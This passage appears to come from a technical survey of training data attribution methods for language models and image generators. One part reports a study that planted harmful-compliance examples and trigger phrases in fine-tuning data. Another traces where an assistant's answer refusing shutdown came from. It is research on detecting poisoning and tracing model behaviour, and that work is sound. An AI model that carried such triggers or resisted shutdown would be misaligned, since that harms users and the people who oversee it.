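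With EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues computed influence for language models of up to 52 billion parameters. They included only the multilayer perceptron blocks, which contain most of a language model's weights, and treated the attention layers as fixed. For the largest models, they also split each layer's curvature into smaller blocks to save memory. Because the approximation separates the layers, an influence score can be split by layer, and it can be split further by token. A token's share of the score does not measure the effect of deleting that token, because its gradient also contains information from surrounding tokens.

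EK-FAC reduces the computation needed for the curvature, but the training gradients must still be computed. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to reduce this work. The first was to score only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this filter excludes texts that are related in meaning and use different words. The second, query batching, keeps the gradients of many queries in memory and compares each training gradient with all of them as soon as it is computed. To make the query gradients fit, the researchers compressed each layer's gradient to rank 32, writing it as a sum of 32 products of a column and a row. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, this takes 64,000 numbers instead of a million. Hundreds of queries could then share one pass over the texts, but the search still covered only a fraction of the training corpus.

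### Compressing the gradients

Compressing the training gradients enough to store them avoids recomputing them for new queries. Random projection shrinks a gradient g with p entries to k numbers, where k is far smaller than p. Each of the k numbers is the sum of the entries of g after each entry is multiplied by +1 or −1 at random. All gradients have to use the same k sets of signs.

The vectors g = (3, 1) and h = (2, −1) have a dot product of 5. With the signs (+, +), the entries of g sum to 4 and those of h to 1, so the product is 4. With (+, −), the sums are 2 and 3, and the product is 6. The two products average 5, the exact dot product. Entries in the same position get the same sign, which cancels when they are multiplied, while products of entries in different positions have their signs flipped half the time and average to zero. Each random set of signs therefore gives an unbiased but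 noisy estimate of the dot product, and averaging k of them shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√k. For gradients of length 1 and k = 65,536, the typical error is around 0.004, and it stays almost the same however many parameters the model has.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, extends this to all the distances within a fixed set of vectors, and papers often cite it to justify compressing gradients. Hu, Hu and Ma (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, object that the lemma does not cover the inverse curvature in the middle of the influence formula. They prove that, without damping, k must be at least the number of directions with nonzero curvature for the projection to preserve influence exactly. With damping, the required size depends on the "effective dimension", which is the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over all directions. Directions with little curvature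 relative to the damping add almost nothing to that sum, so heavier damping allows stronger compression.

For a large model, even the table of random signs used to compress gradients is too large to be practical. Naively compressing the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers takes a projection matrix of 128 terabytes. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, needs only about 1 gigabyte because it compresses the two factors of each layer's gradient separately. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, one 64 × 1,000 matrix compresses the inputs and another compresses the output gradients. Multiplying the compressed factors and summing over tokens gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, without ever forming the full gradient of a million entries. The two matrices can be random or built from the leading eigenvectors that K-FAC finds. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a billion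 tokens of data, LoGra processed up to 6,500 times as much data per second as EK-FAC.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, combined compression with several corrections in a method called TrackStar. For each text, it does the following:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss summed over tokens, for all parameters except the token embeddings. For a query, count only the tokens of the answer.
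2. Divide each entry by that parameter's typical gradient size, which the optimiser has already estimated during training. This prevents a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating.
3. Compress the result from both sides, as LoGra does, into 16 blocks of 4,096 numbers, 65,536 in total.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is an approximate curvature matrix computed from the compressed gradients. Because both the query and the training text get this factor, their dot product contains R⁻¹.
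5. Divide the result by its length.

R mixes two matrices, one from the training texts and one from the queries. Chang and colleagues asked about facts using fixed templates such as "is located in the following country:". With the training-text matrix alone, many of the top results only resembled the template. The query matrix reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. Chang and colleagues chose the proportions of the two matrices so that this affected roughly the 1,000 strongest of the 65,536 components. A single query, or a set of unrelated ones, has no such shared part to remove.

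TrackStar searched all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had seen in training, without filtering them first. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. At this scale, the bottleneck is reading from disk. In one *LoRIF* test on GPT2-small, LoGra took 211 seconds to answer a set of queries and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. *LoRIF* stores each gradient block as one column times one row, so a 64 × 64 block takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. Together with a less demanding version of the curvature matrix, this cut the time to about 7 seconds. The paper's experiments go up to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples.

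*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) saves work without approximation. It keeps a layer's gradient as its two factors when that is more efficient and multiplies them out otherwise. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, the factors take less storage for texts of under 500 tokens. The software ran several attribution methods on models of up to 110 billion parameters using four graphics processors, although these speed tests scored only 512 training sequences per run.

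Different shortcuts can produce different rankings. On a GPT-2-type model, Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97, so they left out EK-FAC's extra pass. But the rankings from query batching and from compressed gradients had correlations with each other of only 0.20 to 0.75. The test used only 16 pairs of queries for each type of question and did not show which of these two methods was closer to the uncompressed scores.

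### Unit normalisation and very short texts

Step 5 of TrackStar divides each gradient by its magnitude, because some texts have large gradients whatever the query is. When the loss is a sum over tokens, these are mostly long texts, and without normalisation Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. *LESS* had the reverse problem because it averaged gradients over tokens. Token gradients partly cancel out in an average, so the shortest texts had the largest gradients. After normalisation, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two corrected gradients and lies between −1 and 1. Of the corrections Chang and colleagues tested, this one improved their rankings of fact-bearing sentences the most.

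Normalisation also means that the top texts are those with a large effect on this query compared with their effect on the model in general. *RelatIF* (2020) introduced such relative measures of influence.

Normalisation favours very short texts more than it should. Suppose that every token contributes a gradient of length 1 in a direction of its own, and that only one token, the name of a city, matches the query. A text of 4 tokens then has a total gradient of length 2, and its cosine with the query is 1/2. A text of 400 tokens has a gradient of length 20 and a cosine of 1/20. Without normalisation both texts would get the same score, but with it the same mention counts ten times as much in the short text. Sindlinger and colleagues saw something similar when they traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia. Of the ten highest-scoring sentences per query, 22% had no finite verb (for example,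 "Buenos Aires, October 23."), which they attribute to the normalisation.

### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the parameters at the end of training, while unrolled differentiation follows the effect of an example's weight through every later step to the final parameters. In a direction with curvature c, each gradient step of size η multiplies an existing shift by 1 − ηc. With η = 0.1 and c = 1, only 0.5% of the shift remains after 50 steps, so examples seen early in training have little effect in that direction. With c = 0.01, 95% of the shift remains.

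Unrolling also corrects the influence formula's overestimates in flat directions, where the loss has little curvature. If an example contributes a constant gradient of 1 to a parameter and the curvature is 0.0001, the formula gives a shift of 10,000. Training for 1,000 steps with a step size of 0.1 moves the parameter by only about 100. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) lists other details that unrolling accounts for, such as changes in the step size and when an example appeared in training.

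Exact unrolling has to go through every step of training. SOURCE, the method from that paper, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Gauss-Newton curvature as constant within each. It can then calculate the effect of a whole segment at once, using checkpoints from each segment rather than a record of every step. However, it misses changes in the gradients and curvature within a segment.

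*MAGIC* (2025) does the full calculation. It treats the entire training run as a function from the weights of the n training examples to the query's loss, and computes the derivative of that function, the metagradient, by working backwards from the last training step to the first. One backward pass produces the scores of all n training examples for a single query. Each additional query needs another pass, so *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) uses compression to recover the scores for many queries together.

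MAGIC needs the same starting parameters and data order as the original run, so its scores apply to one model and not to the average model that the training procedure would produce. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the examples' weights lead to small changes in the final model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) found that whether training is smooth depends on the training settings. Even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line estimate, so it can misjudge the effect of removing an example completely, as it did with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10.

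### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with random sampling. They draw many sets of parameters near the trained ones, favouring those with a low training loss, and record the loss on each training example and on the query for every draw. If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, giving the example more weight lowers the query loss. The score is therefore the covariance of the two losses with a minus sign.

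Sampling approximates the usual formula because the samples spread out further where the loss is flatter. In a bowl-shaped loss, the covariance matrix of the sampled parameters is the inverse of the Hessian of the total loss. For small movements, each loss changes by its gradient times the movement, so the covariance of two losses is approximately the query's gradient times the inverse Hessian times the example's gradient. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the total curvature is 4, so the sampled θ has a variance of 1/4 around the fit. The gradients for the example 10 and the query at 1 are −6 and 3, so the approximate covariance is −6 × 3/4 = −4.5, which equals the influence estimate for removing the 10. The full covariance, which includes the curvature of the two losses, is −4.47.

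To draw the samples, Kreer and colleagues start at the trained parameters and take small gradient steps with added random noise. A penalty that grows with distance from the start pulls the parameters back and has the same role as damping. After each draw, they only need to compute losses on the training examples and queries, which takes less computation and memory than computing and storing a gradient for each one. The method works for any differentiable network, including the attention and normalisation layers that EK-FAC leaves out, and it gives scores for all pairs of tokens at once. Kreer and colleagues ran it on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters.

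Each draw of parameters requires another pass over all the texts of interest, so EK-FAC takes less compute when many queries share its initial computation. Sampling properly around a large network's parameters is also notoriously difficult, and the usual guarantees may not apply. The score's definition includes the strength of the penalty, and no theory yet determines how to set it.

### Learned substitutes

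Another option is to train a separate model to predict influence. AirRep (2025) is a text encoder trained on the measured effects of different subsets of training data on the target model. *Influcoder* (2026) trains an encoder to reproduce the rankings from gradient-based influence. Once trained, such an encoder turns each text into a short vector, so scoring only requires comparing vectors. However, the measurements needed to train the encoder take a lot of computation, and the scores may not carry over to a different model or a very different kind of text.

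The table compares the methods for a training set that is too large to keep all its full gradients.

| Method | Main cost | Passes over the training data | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative solving (LiSSA) | Up to thousands of Hessian-vector products per query | Repeated sampling per query, plus one gradient pass | Final model, training data |
| GradDot, GradCos | One gradient per text | One; none for later queries if compressed gradients are stored | Final model, training data |
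| TracInCP | One gradient per text per checkpoint | One per checkpoint | Several checkpoints, step sizes, training data |
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | Fitting the factors, then one gradient per text | One (K-FAC) or two (EK-FAC) to fit, often on a sample; one more per batch of queries | Final model, training data |
| LoGra, TrackStar | Storing and reading compressed gradients | One gradient pass, then only reads of the stored gradients | Final model, training data; optimiser state for TrackStar |
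| SOURCE | Curvature and gradients for each segment | Several per segment | Checkpoints from each segment, step sizes, training data |
| MAGIC | Going backwards through the whole run for each query | As many as the training run made, for each query | Complete, repeatable training run |
| Bayesian influence functions | Computing losses for every draw | One per draw, without a gradient for each text | Final model, training data |
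| AirRep | Measuring the effects of subsets and training the encoder | One to encode the texts | Ability to train the target model on subsets |

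## How well influence estimates predict the effect of removing data

In Koh and Liang's small image network, the estimated and actual effects of removing training images had a correlation of 0.86. Tests on other networks found much lower correlations. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) first tested a network trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, because a network for such a small problem has few enough parameters that its exact Hessian can be computed and inverted. Basu, Pope and Feizi retrained the network without some of the most influential examples and compared the results with the estimates by rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

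The rank correlation was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and making it deeper also lowered it considerably. Inverting the Hessian approximately instead of exactly made only a small difference, so most of the error came from the influence formula. Basu and colleagues attributed this error partly to the higher curvature of the loss in deep networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they had no reliable standard for comparison because the leave-one-out effects measured by retraining were also noisy.

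Later researchers disputed the reasons for this fragility. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) checked the estimates on problems that meet the convexity assumption, then re-examined the earlier experiments. According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), this work showed that part of the apparent fragility came from the design of the evaluation, and that weight decay alone is not enough to fix the problem.

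### What influence functions approximate in a neural network

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues split the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts. Two of these are approximation errors. Linearisation error comes from treating the model's response as linear, and solver error comes from inverting the curvature matrix only approximately.

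The other three parts are differences in what is being estimated. The warm-start gap arises because retraining usually starts from the initial parameters, while an influence function describes a movement away from the trained ones. If the loss has many minima, the two can end at different parameters. The proximity gap arises because damping holds the parameters near their current values, while retraining has no such restraint. The non-convergence gap arises because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

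Fitting a single value to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 illustrates the non-convergence gap. The full fit is their mean, 4, but suppose training stopped at 3.5. Removing the 3 and then training to the end moves the fit to 4.33, a shift of 0.83. Training to the end without removing the 3 would have produced 0.5 of that shift.

The proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF, leaves out this extra movement. Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped. The PBRF for removing example z is the θ that minimises

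(1/n) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θₛ, xᵢ)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²,

where f(θ, xᵢ) is the network's output for training input xᵢ. The Bregman divergence D is zero if the output stays the same and grows as the output moves away. For squared error and the usual classification loss, the first term amounts to training on the network's own earlier predictions instead of the true labels. This makes θₛ optimal before anything is removed. The second term takes away the loss on z, so the network no longer has a reason to fit it, and the third is the damping penalty.

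In the example, the PBRF without damping moves the fit from 3.5 to 3.67. The influence formula, computed at 3.5, gives 3.63, which is close to the PBRF result but far from the 4.33 that retraining gives.

Bae and colleagues measured all five parts on models ranging from logistic regression to a small transformer language model. For each model, they deleted 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared the outputs of the resulting models. All five parts were small for logistic regression. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps together accounted for most of the mismatch on every task, and the other two parts, the real errors, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. The largest gap varied between tasks, and for the language model it was the non-convergence gap.

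The table gives their rank correlations between influence estimates and three measurements of the change in test loss, for five networks trained on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
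| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals per network, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.3 in either direction, so the individual figures for retraining mean little. But the difference between the first and last columns is hard to explain by chance.

A high influence score for a neural network means that the current model would change a lot if the example were removed and the model otherwise had to keep its predictions. Grosse and colleagues interpret their scores for large language models this way. Such scores are good enough for finding mislabelled images, which Bae and colleagues also tested, but not for determining whether a model trained without a certain document would still behave the same. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from this work that, in general, researchers should state the quantity of interest before judging any approximation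 to it.

Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors, bringing the influence estimate closer to the PBRF, but widens the proximity gap, moving the PBRF further from the result of retraining.

### Failures in fine-tuned language models

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence methods on two 7-billion-parameter language models, Llama 2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one experiment they mixed 20 examples of compliance with harmful requests into ordinary instruction data. Llama 2 complied with 0.24% of a separate set of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 0.48% after fine-tuning on the ordinary data alone, and about 90% after fine-tuning on the mixture, so the harmful examples together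 had clearly caused the change.

When the query is a harmful answer, a useful method should rank a harmful training example first. On Llama 2, three influence methods did this for 92.5% to 95% of queries when half of the fine-tuning data was harmful. When 8% was harmful, the best of them did so for 7.3% of queries, which is no better than picking an example at random. For an answer about insider trading, one method's top result was an example about recycling paper. RepSim, a much simpler method that compares the model's internal activations on the query and on each training example, ranked a harmful example first for 97.7% of queries.

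Two further tests gave similar results. One dataset contained ten kinds of grammatical transformation, and the influence methods on Llama 2 ranked an example of the right kind first for 14% to 39% of queries. The other contained five planted trigger phrases that set off harmful behaviour, and the methods found an example with the right trigger for 26% to 43% of queries. RepSim scored 100% on both tests. But on simple arithmetic problems, every method scored at least 98%.

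Li and colleagues suggest three causes:

1. The curvature correction does almost nothing. In a LoRA model, they argue, the Hessian is close to zero in most directions, so after damping its inverse is nearly the identity matrix divided by λ.
2. It is unclear when fine-tuning has converged. The accuracy of the influence methods varied from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the parameters kept moving after the losses had settled.
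3. Changes in parameters do not track changes in behaviour. Harmful and benign fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of 0.13, but only the harmful data changed its compliance.

The first cause fits their results, since scores with and without the Hessian were about equally accurate. But the mathematical argument is weaker than it looks, because a few steep directions can matter a lot. With λ = 0.1, the approximation multiplies every direction by 10, while the correct factor for a direction with curvature 10 is 0.099. The formula scores only the part of the movement that affects the query, not the distance moved, so the third cause is not really an objection to it.

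Most of these tests also measure retrieval rather than the effect of removal. If 20 harmful examples all teach the same behaviour, removing any one of them may change very little, and a method that correctly predicted this would fail the test. Li and colleagues did run one check with retraining, fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, RepSim's selections produced better models. So the influence methods in this study failed at the practical job of finding the data behind a harmful answer, whatever the reason.

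### The linear datamodeling score

The effect of a single example is small and easily lost in noise. Many recent evaluations therefore use the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which tests predictions about groups of removed examples:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out the same fraction, such as 1% or 50%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
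3. Predict each of these losses by adding up the estimated effects of the examples left out.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded losses, then average it over many queries.

There are six ways to remove two of the four numbers in the example. Each prediction below is the original loss plus the single-example estimates for the two removed numbers. The original loss was 4.5 for the query at 1 and 0.5 for the query at 3.

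| Numbers removed | Query at 1, predicted loss | Actual | Query at 3, predicted loss | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 8.25 | 15.13 | 1.75 | 6.13 |
| 1 and 3 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 6.75 | 10.13 | 1.25 | 3.13 |
| 1 and 10 | 2.25 | 1.13 | −0.25 | 0.13 |
| 2 and 10 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 and 10 | 0.75 | 0.13 | −0.75 | 1.13 |

For the query at 1, the predicted and actual losses are in the same order, so the LDS is a perfect 1, even though the highest loss is almost twice its prediction. For the query at 3, the LDS is still 0.77, even though half of the predicted losses are negative, which is impossible for this loss. A high LDS shows that a method ranks removals well by how much they raise the loss, but not that it predicts the size of the effect accurately.

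### Better curvature, exact derivatives and the right optimiser

Hong and colleagues found that more accurate curvature went with a higher LDS. They tested this because a more accurate Hessian might not improve predictions of retraining if influence functions estimate something else. They trained small networks on 1,797 small images of handwritten digits, left out random halves of the data 100 times and repeated each training run with 50 random seeds, for about 5,000 runs per setting. The exact Hessian scored highest, roughly level with the Gauss-Newton matrix, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC.

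Which approximation lowered LDS the most depended on how long the network had trained. After 10 passes through the data, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix accounted for 72% of the total fall in LDS between the exact Hessian and K-FAC. After 1,000 passes it accounted for only 5%, as expected, because the Gauss-Newton matrix drops a term that shrinks as the model fits its data. By then, ignoring the curvature between layers accounted for the largest share, 47%. Deeper networks had lower scores with every method, which agrees with Basu and colleagues. Bae and colleagues, however, had seen no strong relationship between depth and the parts of the mismatch.

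Hong and colleagues used tiny networks, and their results may not carry over to transformers. On GPT-2-type models, for example, Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement in attribution from EK-FAC's correction to K-FAC. Hong and colleagues also used no damping and discarded directions with almost no curvature, which is not how most people compute influence.

MAGIC, which computes the exact derivative through the whole training run, does far better than any method based on the final parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom, who developed it, compare it in *MAGIC* with EK-FAC and with TRAK, which uses compressed gradients from one or more trained models. When they removed random 1% subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 image classifier, while the other methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned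 on instruction data, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of EK-FAC and TRAK were not of the right order of magnitude.

MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, and its score is clearly lower at 20%, because it computes the slope exactly but still uses it to make a linear prediction. Each query also takes three to five times as much computation as a training run. To make training smooth enough for MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest starting from a model already trained for a few hundred steps, but then the method cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

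*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) tested methods that follow the training run less exactly. The researchers left one example out of one training step, ran the rest of training as before and measured the change in loss. This is a narrower test than removing the example altogether, since the model may still see it in later steps. The largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong optimiser. Like TracIn, earlier methods of this kind assume plain gradient descent, but the researchers trained their models with AdamW, a variant of Adam. Basing the calculation on AdamW's updates raised the rank correlation for GPT-2 from 0.48 to 0.84 at a learning rate (step size) of 10⁻⁵.

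The learning rate made an even bigger difference. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the corrected method reached 0.79 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but only 0.09 at 10⁻³, a common default. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, it reached 0.67 at the lowest rate and 0.28 at the highest. Each training step adds linearisation error, larger steps add more, and the error builds up until training ends. The estimates are therefore best for examples that the model saw late in a fine-tuning run with a low learning rate. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts the size of this error for each example without retraining. Its predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the measured errors, so users could identify which scores are less reliable.

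MAGIC has higher figures, but it would not necessarily do as well here. It was tested on random groups of hundreds of examples, which have larger effects than a single example in a single step, and Ilyas and Engstrom chose smooth training settings.

### One model or the average of many

All these tests compare predictions with a retrained model, and two training runs on the same data can give different models. Suppose retraining without an example gives a query loss of 0.8 half the time and 1.2 the other half. The best possible prediction is 1.0, which is still wrong by 0.2 every time. Ilyas and Engstrom call this part of the error irreducible, because no information about the data can remove it.

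MAGIC avoids the problem because it repeats one run, so there is only one correct answer. EK-FAC's estimates are computed from the final parameters, without the order in which training used the data, so it was at a disadvantage in that comparison. Averaging MAGIC's estimates over many random seeds would give the effect on the training procedure in general, but the effect on one model cannot be recovered from that average.

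Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat the randomness of training as part of what they want to predict. They view each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and define an example's influence as how removing it changes this distribution. The change can be in the average output, the variance, or the overall shape.

Removing a training example can change the distribution of a model's predictions across training runs while hardly changing their average. For example, if a model gives a certain answer a probability of 0.5 in every run, and removing one example makes it 0.1 in half the runs and 0.9 in the others, the average is still 0.5. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a milder case in a simple regression task. The training point whose removal shifted the average prediction the most was different from one whose removal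 shifted it only modestly but made the prediction vary much more from run to run. They also found MNIST images whose removal was predicted by their method to change the variance a lot and the average only a little, and retraining confirmed this.

Their paper also gives a reason why influence functions can work on networks that break the usual assumptions. Under certain conditions, the effect of changing an example's weight, tracked through training, approaches the value given by the influence formula as the run gets longer, even if the loss has many minima. The formula then describes how the distribution of trained models shifts, so it does not require a single best model.

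*f-INE* (2025) reports that reshuffling the training data changes the scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK. Its own method compares two distributions, one with a training example and one without it, and gives the example a high score if they are easy to tell apart. An example whose effect is much smaller than the normal variation between runs therefore gets a low score.

### Groups and near-duplicates

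Near-duplicates can mask each other's effects even without any randomness, and we can calculate by how much in a small model. Suppose one parameter w stores a single fact, which appears in k identical training texts. Each copy adds a loss of ½(1 − w)², and weight decay adds ½w², which pulls w towards zero. The total loss is lowest when w = k/(k + 1).

With one copy, w is 0.5, and removing that copy lowers it to 0. With nine copies, w is 0.9, and removing one lowers it only to 0.889. The nine separate effects add up to 0.1, but removing all nine copies lowers w by 0.9. Each of the nine copies looks almost irrelevant on its own, even though the model has learned the fact better than it did from a single copy. This effect would be weaker for real texts that state the same fact in different words.

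A method can perfectly predict the effect of removing each example on its own and still mispredict the effect of removing a group, because the error comes from adding the individual effects together. According to Hong and colleagues, a 2019 follow-up by Koh and others found that influence functions usually rank the effects of removing different groups well but can get their size badly wrong. Bae and colleagues found that as they removed more of a neural network's training data, linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap also grew.

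### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods that measure the same thing should agree with each other. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven fine-tuned language models. Some methods used gradients, some used the model's internal activations, and the rest used text embeddings from a separate model or counted shared words.

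Methods agreed moderately on how to rank the training examples if they used the same kind of information, but agreed little if they used different kinds. In the second case, the amount of agreement depended on the task. This pattern held across model families and sizes.

This makes it harder to interpret earlier reports that methods needing little compute can replace those needing much more. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that two methods may often agree on which of two texts matters more but rank the whole training set differently. That may be enough for selecting data, but the comparison involved no retraining, so it cannot show which method was right. Only the gradient-based methods are designed to estimate the effect of including an example. RepSim finds examples that the model represents in a similar way, and its success at finding harmful fine-tuning data is not evidence that it predicts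 the effect of removing any of those examples.

### Attribution decay in image generators

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) directly measured the effect of removing training images instead of estimating it. They studied diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. Each model was an ensemble of separately trained networks that each predicted the cleaned-up image, and the ensemble averaged their predictions. To remove a training image, the researchers switched off every network trained on it.

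Each training image goes to a different subset of the networks in an ensemble, so switching off that subset removes the image. With four networks there are six possible pairs, so six images can each go to a different pair. Switching off networks 1 and 2 completely removes the image that went only to those two, but no others, because every other image also went to network 3, network 4 or both. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly as networks are added. In principle, 20 networks are enough for 184,756 images if each image goes to a different set of 10. Removing each image by retraining would take a separate run per image.

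For each generated image, Dai and Gifford repeated the generation with the same random noise, leaving out one training image at a time. They called the largest change in the generated image the counterfactual radius. If this radius is small, no single training image had much effect on the result. They did this for 24 ensembles trained on 256 to 162,770 images from seven collections, including handwritten digits, photographs of celebrities and artworks.

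The radius shrank as the training set grew, an effect called attribution decay. The decline followed a power law fairly closely for differences between pixels (R² = 0.85) and more loosely for differences measured by a model that compares what images depict (R² = 0.59). The effect of removing all photographs of a person, or all works by an artist, also shrank as the training set grew. For one image from an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest training image was a 15th-century painting that may be by Robert Campin, and removing all of Campin's works changed the result considerably. For another image, from an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works left the result largely the same.

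Attributing a generated image to the training image it most resembles can also be misleading, because with larger training sets, the generated image more often did not depend on that training image.

The radius might shrink simply because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To check this, Dai and Gifford divided MNIST into 96 parts and removed one part at a time, so that the share removed stayed the same. The radius still shrank as the dataset grew from 256 to 8,192 images. It also shrank when every image appeared equally often in training, and when the models generated images from text prompts.

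Averaging several networks in an ensemble could also dilute the effect of any one image, so the researchers trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models on MNIST, leaving out each image in turn from sets of 256 and 1,024. The decay appeared in these models too, but the evidence for larger datasets comes only from ensembles. Gifford said in MIT's *When AI art has no author* that "all previous methods were approximate". Switching off the networks does remove an image's influence completely, but this exact result applies to an unusual kind of model.

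In a version of MNIST with only black and white pixels, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed identical no matter which training image was removed. Every leave-one-out score for these images is exactly zero, so even a better attribution method would have no effect to find. Most of the other images changed, usually only slightly when the training set was large.

Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing an output to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's commercial image generators, some of which train on about a billion images. This conclusion extrapolates well beyond the dataset sizes they tested. They also note an exception: large commercial models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, at a rate of around one in a million. Their result does not rule out attribution to larger groups. An image that would change little if any one landscape painter's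 work were removed from the training data might look quite different if all landscape painters' work were removed.

The authors conjecture that large datasets contain the same useful features many times over, much like the nine copies of a fact. If so, removing near-duplicates should make outputs easier to attribute, but they have not tested this. They also think other kinds of model are likely to show attribution decay, because the redundancy is in the data, but so far they have shown it only for image generators, not for language models.

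## What influential training text looks like

Most of what researchers know about the training text behind a language model's answers comes from scoring many passages for influence and reading the highest-scoring ones. Grosse and colleagues did this in 2023 for four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Their queries included answers from an AI assistant, word problems, code and simple sentences to complete. For each query, they used EK-FAC to score millions of 512-token passages from the pretraining data, the general text a model learns from before it is fine-tuned into an assistant. The models are small and old by today's standards, but later studies still build on these findings.

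### How concentrated influence is

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" gives a passage an influence of 1 if adding one more copy of it to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole answer by e, about 2.7, shortening the answer's code length by 1.44 bits. For the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight plotted queries had a passage above 1. Each answer contained much more than 1.44 bits of information, so no single passage could account for it.

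The scores were still very unequal. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query, though 1% of millions of passages is still tens of thousands of texts. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language summary of the work, places the result between two extremes, a model that splices together a handful of examples and one that draws evenly on millions. The percentages are crude because they ignore negative influence, and Grosse and colleagues suspected that these figures understate the concentration.

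When the query was a famous quotation, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, the 100 most influential passages all contained it almost word for word. The researchers found no sign of such copying in the assistant's ordinary answers, although they could not rule out subtler kinds of memorization.

### Shared words and shared themes

In one query, an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the refusal, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little or nothing to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which an AI named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man close to death in a desert.

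The top passages for other queries changed in the same way. One query was a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends. The smaller model's example was a legal text about the clips that hold up a lift, while one of the larger model's top passages contained worked sums about how many friends four girls have. Grosse and colleagues also translated the shutdown query into Korean and Turkish and measured the influence of the top ten English passages on the translations. The influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. Simple facts were an exception, since even the smallest model's top passages often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

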